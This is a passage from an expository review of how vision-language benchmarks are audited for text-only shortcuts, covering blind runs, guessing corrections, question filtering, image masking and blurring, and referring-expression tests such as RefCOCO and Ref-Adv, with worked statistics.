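They computed it for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six tests. These were VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM, MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA (which uses microscope images) and two video tests, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were towards the top of that range.

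The team also reports that blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the pictures added in every pairing of model and test, so every mirage score was above 50%. Their raw counts don't quite match this. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly, or 32%, and the images added another 37 points. That gives a mirage score of 47%, and the counts for MedXpertQA-MM give 49%. Perhaps the counts come from a different run than the headline figures.

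A more serious problem is that correct guesses raise the score. Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions, and a model scores 50% without pictures and 75% with them. Random guessing would also score 50%, so everything the model achieved beyond guessing came from the pictures. Yet its mirage score is 67%, which suggests that it could do two thirds of the test without them. Such tests are in use. The VQA-RAD test set, for example, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions.

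A simple model of guessing supplies a correction. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at the chance level $c$, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing the blind $k$ by the sighted $k$ gives

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{blind accuracy} - c}{\text{sighted accuracy} - c}.$$

In the yes-or-no example this is $(50-50)/(75-50) = 0$, as it should be. The next table applies both formulas to the published counts, with chance set at 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues list five options (A to E) for the first two benchmarks and four (A to D) for MMMU-Pro.

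| Test | Model | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
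| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers each score by 11 to 22 points, but none comes near zero, so the models do answer a good share of these questions from text. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three with pictures, depends least on text.

Even the corrected score can mislead if some answers are more common than others. In an October 2026 study of 3D reasoning, researchers asked three models about objects built from coloured blocks without showing them the images. Asked how many floors of the object were visible, all three models answered "3" every time and scored 43%. On another set of questions they all answered "0" every time and scored 51%. The researchers also gave a question about volume five options, with the correct one always in the middle.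 Gemma4-31B picked the middle option on every item and scored 100% without the images. With $c$ at 20%, that would look like perfect reasoning from text. A better value for $c$ is the accuracy of the best fixed answer, which none of the models beat in these cases.

### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Both scores describe a whole test. Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a method for repairing a test. Each model being compared first takes the test without the pictures. The experimenter deletes every question that at least one model answered correctly, then runs all the models on the remaining questions with the pictures included. The team did this for three tests, using GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models.

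| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Lucky guesses could account for many of the questions B-Clean removed, so the share that don't need their picture may be lower than three quarters. A random guesser misses a five-option question 80% of the time, so three independent guessers all miss it $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the time. B-Clean would therefore delete about 49% of the questions even from a test that nobody could answer without the pictures. It deleted 77% of MicroVQA. On four-option questions such as MMMU-Pro's, random guessing would remove 58%, and B-Clean removed 75%.

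On MicroVQA, the three models' blind successes overlapped hardly more than they would have if they were unrelated. Deleting every question on the three lists removed 77% of the test, and the models' blind scores imply a total of 79% for unrelated lists. If the test contained a fixed set of questions that any good model could answer from text, the models would mostly have succeeded on the same ones, and the total would have been close to the longest single list, which is 45% of the test. The overlap was larger on the other two tests. Deletion removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro, whereas unrelated lists would have removed 82% and 85%.

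The cleaned scores have a related problem. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is 37 correct answers out of 240, while random guessing among five options would average 48, or more if some questions have fewer options. A guesser would score this low only about one time in twenty. Bad luck could explain the score, but the way B-Clean selects questions would also push scores below chance. For example, a model that can't read microscope images might always pick the option that sounds best, with or without the image, and score 20% on the full test. B-Clean would delete exactly the questions it got right, leaving it with a score of zero. After cleaning, 20% is therefore no longer the expected score for a model that learns nothing from the images.

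B-Clean also removes questions on which the image seems to have helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and B-Clean removed 604 of them. GPT-5.1 had answered only 456 questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the removed questions wrong without the image and right with it. B-Clean removed these because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

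Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They still give some weight to the changes in the models' ranking on two of the three tests, but those changes are tiny. After the cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, and Gemini 3 Pro stays first on all three tests.

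### Filtering with 27 models

With more models in the blind run, the luck problem gets worse unless the rule for deleting a question becomes stricter. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, give the formula: if $M$ models guess at random among $N$ options, at least one of them is right with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^M.$$

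If 27 models guess at a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 99.96%. DatBench, a cleaned collection of 33 existing datasets filtered with 27 open models, therefore uses a different cut-off for each kind of question. For most open-ended questions, one correct answer without the image is enough to discard the question, because a model is unlikely to guess free text. For four-option questions, the paper gives the example of discarding a question when more than six models answer it correctly without the image. The filter removed 54% of the 471,120 questions overall, ranging from 72% of general questions about photographs to 16% of questions on diagrams and tables.

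A cut-off of six is still too low. If all 27 models guess at random on a four-option question, an average of 6.75 will be right, and seven or more will be right 53% of the time. The rule would then delete about half of the questions that contain no textual clue. To delete only about 5% of them, it would have to require at least 11 correct models. Even 11 may be too few, because real models share biases, such as favoring the longest option, so their lucky guesses tend to fall on the same questions.

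The 72% figure for general questions needs separate caution because nearly all of those questions come from VQA-v2, a rebalanced version of the Visual Question Answering dataset that pairs pictures with different answers to the same question. A model without the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it gets at most one right. If one picture shows yellow bananas and the other green ones, the filter will tend to delete the yellow item and keep the green one. But the full pair was a good test, because only a model that used the pictures could get both right. The remaining questions lean towards surprising answers, which a model could also learn to exploit.

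Joshi and colleagues also report the difference in accuracy with and without the pictures. It is 60 points for counting and 42 for locating objects, but only 13 for mathematics and 15 for spatial reasoning. They take the last two figures to mean that models rely heavily on textual patterns. That is plausible for mathematics, since the blind filter removed 48% of those questions. But it removed only 19% of the spatial questions, and models did badly on those even with the pictures (Qwen3-VL-8B scored 13% on the original versions), so they had little accuracy to lose without the pictures.

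To score models, the same paper uses a method that guards better against luck. The model answers each multiple-choice question several times, with the options in rotated order, and gets credit only if it is right every time. A guesser passes a four-option question with probability $(1/4)^4$, or one in 256, and a model that always picks the third option never passes. Using this method on blind runs would show which questions a model can answer from text and which it got right once by luck.

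### Training on the test set

A blind run can only find clues that today's models already use. If most rooms in a test have about the same floor area but no current model uses that pattern, a blind run will miss it, and a later model could still learn it. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025), Ellis Brown and colleagues suggest that designers look for such patterns by training a model on the test set, which would normally be cheating.

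Brown and colleagues split a test's questions into several parts, train a language model on the text and answers of all parts but one, and have it predict the answers in the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so every question gets a prediction from a model that never saw its answer. Since the model has no pictures, any accuracy above that of always giving the best fixed answer must come from the text. Each question also gets a score for how predictable it is, and the test's designer can remove the most predictable ones and repeat the process. Brown and colleagues found non-visual patterns in all four tests they tried, including VSI-Bench, which asks about sizes, distances and counts in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which asks about counts and positions in still images.

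The text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA did much the same thing with an official training set. B-Clean has a similar optional step, in which a text-only model learns from a test's training set and the questions already deleted, but Asadi and colleagues skipped it when producing the scores above.

As with ReXVQA, success in this audit shows that a pattern exists but not that other models exploit it. The audit is therefore more useful for designing a test than for judging a particular model. It can also miss patterns, especially in a small test that gives the language model few examples to learn from.

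### Hiding part of the picture

All of these tests remove the whole picture, so they can't show whether a model uses the right part of it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) went further in *Seeing without Looking*, using a series of open models. Their main test was POPE, in which a model has to say whether a picture contains a certain object, such as a baseball glove.

The first test deleted visual tokens at random between the encoder and the language model. With three quarters of the tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of their tokens removed than with none removed.

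This result is weaker than it looks. If a picture becomes 256 tokens, a random quarter still leaves 64 spread over the whole scene. The encoder has also mixed information between patches by then, so a token from the wall may contain information about the glove. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test on the pixels. With three quarters of the image area blacked out, the seven models scored 76–81% on POPE, compared with 94–98% on intact pictures and 50–57% with no picture. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 81%, which preserves about two thirds of its normal margin over chance. The researchers consider this a small loss for so much damage, but it is hard to say what loss to expect without knowing how people would do on the same pictures. Heavy random noise did far more harm, lowering scores to 54–75%, and Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse than it had with no picture.

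When the researchers added "unknown" as a third answer in the same experiments, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the very noisy pictures but never when there was no picture. Gemma-3-12B behaved almost identically. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown" in any condition.

The most informative experiments alter the object named in the question. Lan and colleagues took POPE items whose correct answer is "yes" and used other AI tools to find the object and trace its outline. In one version they painted the object black. In another they painted over the whole rectangle around it. In a third, Google's Gemini 3 replaced the object with something unrelated, which changed the correct answer to "no". The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

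| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

High numbers in the second and third columns don't prove much, because a black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove, at the end of a player's arm, is good evidence of a glove. Even a black rectangle in that position usually hides one. In the last column, though, "yes" is wrong, and every model still gave that answer at least a quarter of the time.

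Comparing the last two columns says more than either does alone. If a model paid no attention to the region around the object, it wouldn't matter whether that region held a black rectangle or a shoe. For Qwen3-VL-8B it mattered a great deal, since the "yes" rate was 84% with the rectangle and 34% with the replacement. That model evidently looks at the region, and fills in what is likely when it can't see. LLaVA-1.5-7B went only from 71% to 63%, which is much closer to ignoring the region. (This assumes that the pictures with replaced objects are similar to the rest of the set.)

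An answer can also stay the same while the model's support for it weakens. Lan and colleagues track this with the decision margin,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}).$$

If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.73 and 0.27, the margin (the natural log of their ratio) falls from 3.9 to 1.0, but the model still answers "yes". In their data, the margin fell with every edit but stayed above its level in the blind run. Counting changed answers therefore understates how much the hidden region affects a model.

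### Blurring the place that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures these shifts in probability directly. For each question, a program picks out the main noun phrase, finds the matching region and blurs it. (If it can't find the region with confidence, it blurs the whole picture.) The model's sensitivity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between its next-token probabilities before and after the blur:

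$$\sum_t p(t \mid x, q)\, \log \frac{p(t \mid x, q)}{p(t \mid x_\sigma, q)},$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x_\sigma$ the blurred one, $q$ the question and $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. Zero means that the blur made no difference.

Zhang calls a question insensitive if this number is below 0.05. For six open models on three tests, the share of insensitive questions ranged from 40% to 97%. It was usually highest on HallusionBench, whose charts and diagrams don't suit a method that blurs one object. The cut-off is fairly generous, too. If "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" takes up the difference, the result in natural logarithms is

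$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037,$$

so the question counts as insensitive even though the blur doubled the probability of "no".

As a control, the study also blurred the whole picture for a sample of 200 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive on 6% of them, compared with 41.5% when only the relevant region was blurred. The model was using the picture on nearly all of these questions, but on many of them it did not need the region that the program had selected.

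Zhang argues that the encoder registers the missing detail but the language model fails to use it. To test this, a probe was trained for each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. On 83 insensitive questions, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed on only 2–11%. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71. But random guessing would be right half the time, so an encoder that had registered nothing would still show a gap of 0.50 if the answer never changed. A probe can also detect blur when the picture still contains enough evidence to answer the question, just as a person can see that a picture of a dog is slightly blurry and still recognize the dog.

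The October 2026 study of 3D objects has stronger evidence for the same idea, because its probe was trained to predict the answer itself, the number of blocks of each colour in an object. Using the vectors that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model, the probe got every count right for 65% of the objects, while the model itself did so for 3%. The comparison isn't quite even, since the probe had trained on 800 such objects, but the model reached 68.6% after similar training of its language part only. The vectors therefore already contained the visual information, and the model made little use of it before that training.

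### When an unchanged answer is innocent

The main objection to hiding tests is that a model can use a picture properly and still give the same answer after the edit. The evidence may appear more than once in the picture, such as when a second glove lies on the grass, or the question may be easy enough to answer from a blurry view. Lan and colleagues list redundancy among their possible explanations.

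Several of Zhang's results fit the objection well. Blurring the whole picture usually did change the output, as it would if the rest of the picture had been supplying the evidence. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Zhang attributes this to similarities in how their encoders learned, but questions with redundant evidence would produce the same agreement. Insensitivity is also not a reliable sign of error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

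The objection is weaker when the answer is wrong, because redundant evidence can't explain an answer that the evidence contradicts. Zhang shows six questions on which three models were more than 99% confident in a wrong answer, sometimes denying an object in plain view. Blurring the region barely affected the models.

For correct answers, a control can meet the objection by editing the picture so that the correct answer changes. After someone replaces the glove with a shoe, nothing in the picture should still support "yes", however many clues did before. A person needs to check each edited picture, because a second glove left in the background would make "yes" correct. The test also needs a second edit of about the same size that does not change the correct answer, such as a change to the fence behind the player. Otherwise a model that says "no" whenever a picture looks edited will pass.

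Scoring the original and edited pictures as a minimal pair, with credit only when both answers are right, also prevents a model from scoring well by giving a fixed answer. A model that always says "yes" scores zero, and one that guesses scores 25%. If the pictures with replaced objects are typical of the set, Lan and colleagues' percentages imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B would get between 34% and 37% of the pairs right and Qwen3-VL-4B between 66% and 73%. Older models would then do barely better than guessing on a test where their ordinary accuracy is 94%.

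### What each test can establish

The tests answer different questions, so a good result on one doesn't make up for a missing control on another.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Blind run, corrected for the best fixed answer | How much of a score text alone can earn | Whether the model relied on text when it had the picture |
| Deleting questions answered blind | A harder set, if the rule allows for luck | Absolute visual ability, or the share of questions that need no picture |
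| Text-only training on the test set | That the test contains a pattern a learner can exploit | That a particular model exploits it |
| Deleting visual tokens | That the model can manage with fewer tokens | Which objects it used, since tokens share information |
| Blacking out or blurring a region | That the region mattered, if the answer changes | That the model ignored the region, if the answer stays the same |
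| Changing the object so that the answer changes, with an irrelevant edit for comparison | Whether this answer follows the relevant part of the picture | Whether the model would do the same for other questions or kinds of picture |

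## Matching a phrase to the right object

If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture contains a baseball glove, and "no" after someone replaces the glove with a shoe, it has used the right part of the picture. But the question only names a kind of object. People often want a particular one, such as the cup behind the lamp or the dog that isn't on a lead, when the picture contains several cups or dogs. To find it, a model has to combine the words correctly and check each candidate against them. If it fails at either step, it can describe the wrong cup even when it uses detailed information from the picture.

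### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (2022), by Tristan Thrush and colleagues, tests whether models can use word order to match captions to photographs. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. An item in this style might pair a photo of a cup on a book with a photo of a book on a cup. A model that only checks for a cup and a book can't match the captions to the photos.

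The model gives a number $s(C, I)$ for how well caption $C$ fits image $I$. Suppose $C_0$ belongs with $I_0$ and $C_1$ with $I_1$. The model earns the *text score* on an item if it prefers the right caption for each image,

$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad \text{and} \quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1),$$

and the *image score* if it prefers the right image for each caption,

$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_0, I_1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_1, I_0).$$

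The *group score* requires all four comparisons to be correct. (A later analysis, *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), swaps the names "text score" and "image score".) A model that scored the four pairings at random would earn the text score 25% of the time, and the image score equally often. It would earn the group score one time in six, because the two correct pairings must get the two highest of the four numbers, and there are six ways to choose two from four. A chat model that guesses on four separate either-or questions would earn the group score only one time in 16, so a group score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model gave its answers.

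The clearest recent figures come from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). They cover CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, and SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same kind.

| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 31.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.3% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
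| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |

It may seem odd that trained models do worse than random numbers. An invented example shows how it can happen.

| | "a cup on a book" | "a book on a cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cup on a book | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Photo of a book on a cup | 0.24 | 0.25 |

This model earns the text score because it rates the right caption slightly higher for each photo. It misses the image score because it rates the first photo higher than the second for both captions, perhaps because the cup and book are easier to see in the first. A model with an image score below chance may therefore still be sensitive to word order, but word order affects its ratings less than other differences between the photos do.

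*BEiTScore* (2026) presents two cross-encoders that consistently beat chance on the test. A cross-encoder processes the picture and the caption together, whereas CLIP turns each into a separate vector and then compares the two. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes the gains in chat models up to GPT-4V as measurable but limited, and notes that models often identify the right objects but swap their roles. It also warns that the test is small. With 400 items, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Some items also need skills other than reading word order, such as understanding figurative language or children's drawings.

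None of this establishes how well current chat models handle word order. Tests that require these models to point at an object provide better evidence.

### Scoring a box

A *referring expression* is a phrase meant to pick out one particular object. In the standard test, the model receives a picture and a phrase and returns a bounding box, four numbers that mark the edges of a rectangle around the object. The scorer compares it with the reference box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

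$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the model's box and the correct box are both squares with sides of 100 pixels, and the model's box is 30 pixels too far to the right. They share $70 \times 100 = 7{,}000$ square pixels and together cover $20{,}000 - 7{,}000 = 13{,}000$, so the IoU is 0.54. This passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75. The model's box could be off by 33 pixels and still pass at 0.5, but by only 14 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.9.

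A model's score can depend heavily on the threshold. In Pang and Oh (2026), *Chain-of-Caption*, the open model NVILA-8B scored 82.3% on a popular test at a threshold of 0.5, 39.8% at 0.7 and 4.2% at 0.9. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored less than 6 points higher at 0.5 but more than 40 points higher at 0.9. NVILA had evidently found most of the objects but drawn loose boxes around them. The lowest threshold is therefore the most useful for judging whether a model chose the right object, although in a crowded picture a loose box around one cup can include part of the next one. Scores below use 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

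### Weaknesses of the RefCOCO tests

For about a decade, researchers have mostly measured this ability with three related datasets, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. Phrases in the first two average 3.6 words, and of the two, only RefCOCO allows words about location. RefCOCOg's phrases average 8.4 words. Many current models score around 90% or more on all three, even though the phrases often contain typos and mistakes, as Pang and Oh point out.

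Doubts about such scores predate these results. In 2018, Volkan Cirik and two colleagues found that a system could often pick out the target without reading the phrase. In 2020, Arjun Akula and colleagues shuffled the words of RefCOCOg phrases and found that performance stayed largely intact.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *Ref-Adv*. If a picture contains only one man, a model can find "the man" without reading the rest of the phrase. A longer phrase doesn't necessarily make the model read all of it, because each extra detail gives the model another way to find him. For "the tall man in a red hat holding a dog", the word "hat" is enough if only one man in the picture wears one. Dong and colleagues call this a grounding shortcut, and found that a Qwen model's accuracy could rise with the length of the phrase.

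They also argue that the older pictures contain too few distractors, meaning other objects of the same kind as the target. Their own statistics support this for RefCOCOg, which averages 1.64 per picture, but not for RefCOCO. RefCOCO averages 3.99, almost the same as their new test, and differs from it in how closely the distractors fit the phrase.

High scores also no longer distinguish well between models. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter models. Youtu-VL scored higher than Qwen3.5 on RefCOCO (93.2% vs. 90.1%) but lower on Ref-Adv (48.5% vs. 59.3%).

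### How Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv

Ref-Adv has 5,000 phrases for objects in 2,833 photographs from two public collections. Dong and colleagues chose photographs with at least three objects of the target's kind, so every target has at least two distractors. They also wanted each photograph to contain a *hard distractor*, one that fits part of the phrase but not all of it.

The researchers had GPT-4o write about 4,000 of the phrases in two steps. After their software marked each candidate object with a number, GPT-4o picked the two most similar objects and listed details that distinguish the pair from the other candidates, and details that distinguish the two from each other. Suppose a table holds five cups, two of them red, and one of the red cups is chipped. "Red" separates the pair from the rest, and "chipped" separates the two red cups. In the second step, GPT-4o combined one detail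 of each kind into a phrase, such as "the red cup that isn't chipped", because neither detail is enough alone. When the researchers had tried to get the phrase in a single step, GPT-4o kept adding unnecessary details.

People wrote the remaining phrases. Three annotators then checked each phrase. They first looked for the object in the unmarked picture, then saw the reference box and could reconsider. The researchers kept a phrase only if all three judged it correct and unambiguous and confirmed the hard distractor. Only 18.7% of GPT-4o's phrases were kept. The final phrases average 11.5 words, and 21% contain an explicit negation, compared with 1–3% in the older datasets.

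### Taking the phrase apart

To check that the new test depends on the whole phrase, Dong and colleagues altered the phrases in three ways without changing the pictures. They replaced each phrase with "the one", scrambled its words, or had another language model rewrite it with one randomly chosen descriptor removed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Phrase given to the model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
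|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words scrambled | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

In the last row, the model gets the picture but no useful text, the reverse of a blind run. Dong and colleagues attribute the higher scores on the older datasets to regularities that the model may have learned from the same sources. That is possible, but people also tend to describe prominent objects, and fewer distractors make guessing easier. With 1.64 distractors per picture on RefCOCOg, a random choice among objects of the right kind would succeed almost 40% of the time.

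Scrambling the phrase lowers the model's score by 14.6 points on RefCOCOg and 16.8 on Ref-Adv. Because the model started from a far lower score on Ref-Adv, it lost 29% of its score there, compared with 16% on RefCOCOg. The scrambled phrase keeps 54% of the original phrase's gain over "the one" on Ref-Adv, compared with 72% on RefCOCOg. By either measure, word order matters more on the new test. Part of the loss may come simply from the strangeness of the text, since people don't normally type "with yellow red ball stripes a".

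Deleting a descriptor lowers the score much less. The model lost 6.4 points on Ref-Adv, or 11% of its score, compared with about 5% on RefCOCOg. Dong and colleagues conclude that their test has far fewer shortcuts. The relative loss is about twice as large, but still smaller than the test's design would suggest. If "red" and "isn't chipped" are both necessary to identify a cup, deleting either leaves at least two cups that fit. A perfect model would then have to guess, and its score would fall from 100% to about 50%.

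The loss could be small because many phrases still contain unnecessary details despite the careful construction, in which case some shortcuts remain and the test is easier than intended. But the model may also have ignored the deciding detail from the start, which would make it worse than its score suggests. If it used "red" to narrow the choice to two cups and then guessed, it would score about 50% whether or not the phrase mentioned the chip. Its actual scores of 58.3% and 51.9% fit this quite well, and Dong and colleagues report that models often choose the hard distractor. Giving the shortened phrases to people would help to separate the two explanations, because people could still find the target if the deleted detail was unnecessary.

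### Size and thinking

Dong and colleagues released 1,142 of the items as a public subset called Ref-Adv-s and tested three generations of Qwen models on it. The next table covers Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" models are separate versions trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Size (parameters) | Direct answer | Asked to reason first | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.5% | 25.2% | 44.4% |
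| 4 billion | 41.9% | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion | 47.2% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| 32 billion | 53.4% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 235 billion | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.1% |

Larger models do better, but the thinking version with 4 billion parameters matches a model almost 60 times its size that answers directly. Asking an ordinary model to reason first helps less, so the gain seems to come from both the extra training and the extra text.

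Progress has slowed among the highest-scoring models. Qwen3.5, the newest generation in the comparison, scored 67.3% with 27 billion parameters and 68.0% with 397 billion. On 1,142 items, that difference is well within sampling error. Settings can change the score by more than that. The 27-billion version scored 64.3% when Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, ran it themselves.

Special training can do much to make up for a model's small size. Gao, Fang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.6 million examples, using a method that lets it locate intermediate objects before the target. It scored 67.7% on Ref-Adv, compared with 42.5% for the model they started from. Other models can still fail to keep track of the objects they mention along the way. On the same team's test of that ability, GPT-5.6 Sol located every object correctly in only 12.7% of the sequences.

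Thinking brought a smaller gain on a second benchmark, *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 items, 1,000 for each of six tasks that range from colours and positions to chains of relations and phrases with no match. The main score is an average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so it also depends on how tightly a model draws its boxes. On this score, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B beat the ordinary version by 1.5 points for relations and 1.0 for objects described through everyday knowledge. The same two versions were 12 points apart on Ref-Adv-s.

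### Do more distractors make it harder?

Dong and colleagues report that models do worse when there are more distractors. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 69.6% on Ref-Adv-s with two or three distractors and 56.6% with seven or more. The largest Qwen3.5 model's score fell by almost the same amount, from 70.1% to 56.6%.

The 13-point fall overstates the problem, however, because guessing also gets harder. Picking at random among the objects of the right kind succeeds 25–33% of the time with two or three distractors and at most 12.5% of the time with seven or more. With those chance levels, the previous section's correction for guessing gives an estimate that Qwen3-VL-235B identified the right object without guessing in about 57% of items in the easier group and about 50% in the harder one. The harder group has only 129 items, so its score has a margin of error of almost 9 points.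 On the full test, the fall was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 58.3% overall and 55.6% with seven or more distractors when prompted to reason.

Sato and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B, a later model, did not do worse with more distractors. Averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it scored 50.9% with two or three distractors and 54.3% with seven or more. It also scored higher on phrases with a negation (57.5%) than on those without (48.7%). The two sets of phrases may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that negation helps, but it is evidence against the idea that words like "not" are the main obstacle.

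Crowded pictures may be difficult partly because the objects in them are smaller. A picture with nine cups usually shows smaller cups than a picture with three. When Gao, Li and colleagues sorted part of their test by difficulty, average accuracy fell by 21 points as distractors increased and by 26 points as the target shrank. It fell by 11 points as phrases went through more intermediate objects, as in "the cup beside the lamp on the desk". They did not separate the effects of these factors. Small targets are also becoming more common in tests. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 73% of the targets cover less than 1% of the picture. A low score on such pictures may mean that the model has trouble detecting small objects, rather than that it misinterprets the phrase.

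### Closed models and the missing human score

The commercial models in the Ref-Adv study are old by now. GPT-4o had the best result on the full test, 63.7% when prompted to reason, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.2%. Neither model was good at producing coordinates, so for these two only, another program outlined and numbered the objects, and the model just had to name a number. The model therefore didn't have to draw a box, but its score depended on the outlines. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% without numbered outlines, so its 4.6-point gap with GPT-4o doesn't show which model is better at reading phrases.

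Gemini's scores also differ widely between two tests of the same skill. On RefBench-PRO it scored 9.6%, below every open model in that comparison. The stricter thresholds explain some of the gap, since Gemini averaged only 28.3% across thresholds on Ref-Adv. The rest may come from harder pictures or from the coordinate format the testers requested. Some models expect pixels and others a fraction of the picture's width, so Dong and colleagues adapted their prompts to each model's conventions. Without this adjustment, a model can choose the right object and still score zero because its coordinates are in the wrong format.

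No human score exists for Ref-Adv. All the annotators approved the remaining phrases, so people can presumably solve most of them, but each annotator gave a final verdict after seeing the answer. Ref-Adv does not report how often their first attempts were right. Without that number, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 68% and 100% is due to the models.

Sato and colleagues combined Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and a Nemotron model by choosing the region most of them agreed on, which raised accuracy to 69.8%. For about 22% of the items, none of the three had located the target. Models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes, but their errors still overlap a good deal, with an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.63 within one company's family. The shared failures might be objects that all current models find hard, or phrases that are wrong or ambiguous despite the checks.

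Disagreement between models is still a useful warning sign. In another trio of models, the Qwen model gave the same answer in at least seven of eight repeated samples on 618 items. That answer was right 85% of the time when at least one of the other two models agreed with it, and 33% of the time when neither did. The second group has only 39 items, but it suggests that a model can consistently choose a similar-looking object, and that asking it again won't reveal the mistake.

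### When nothing matches

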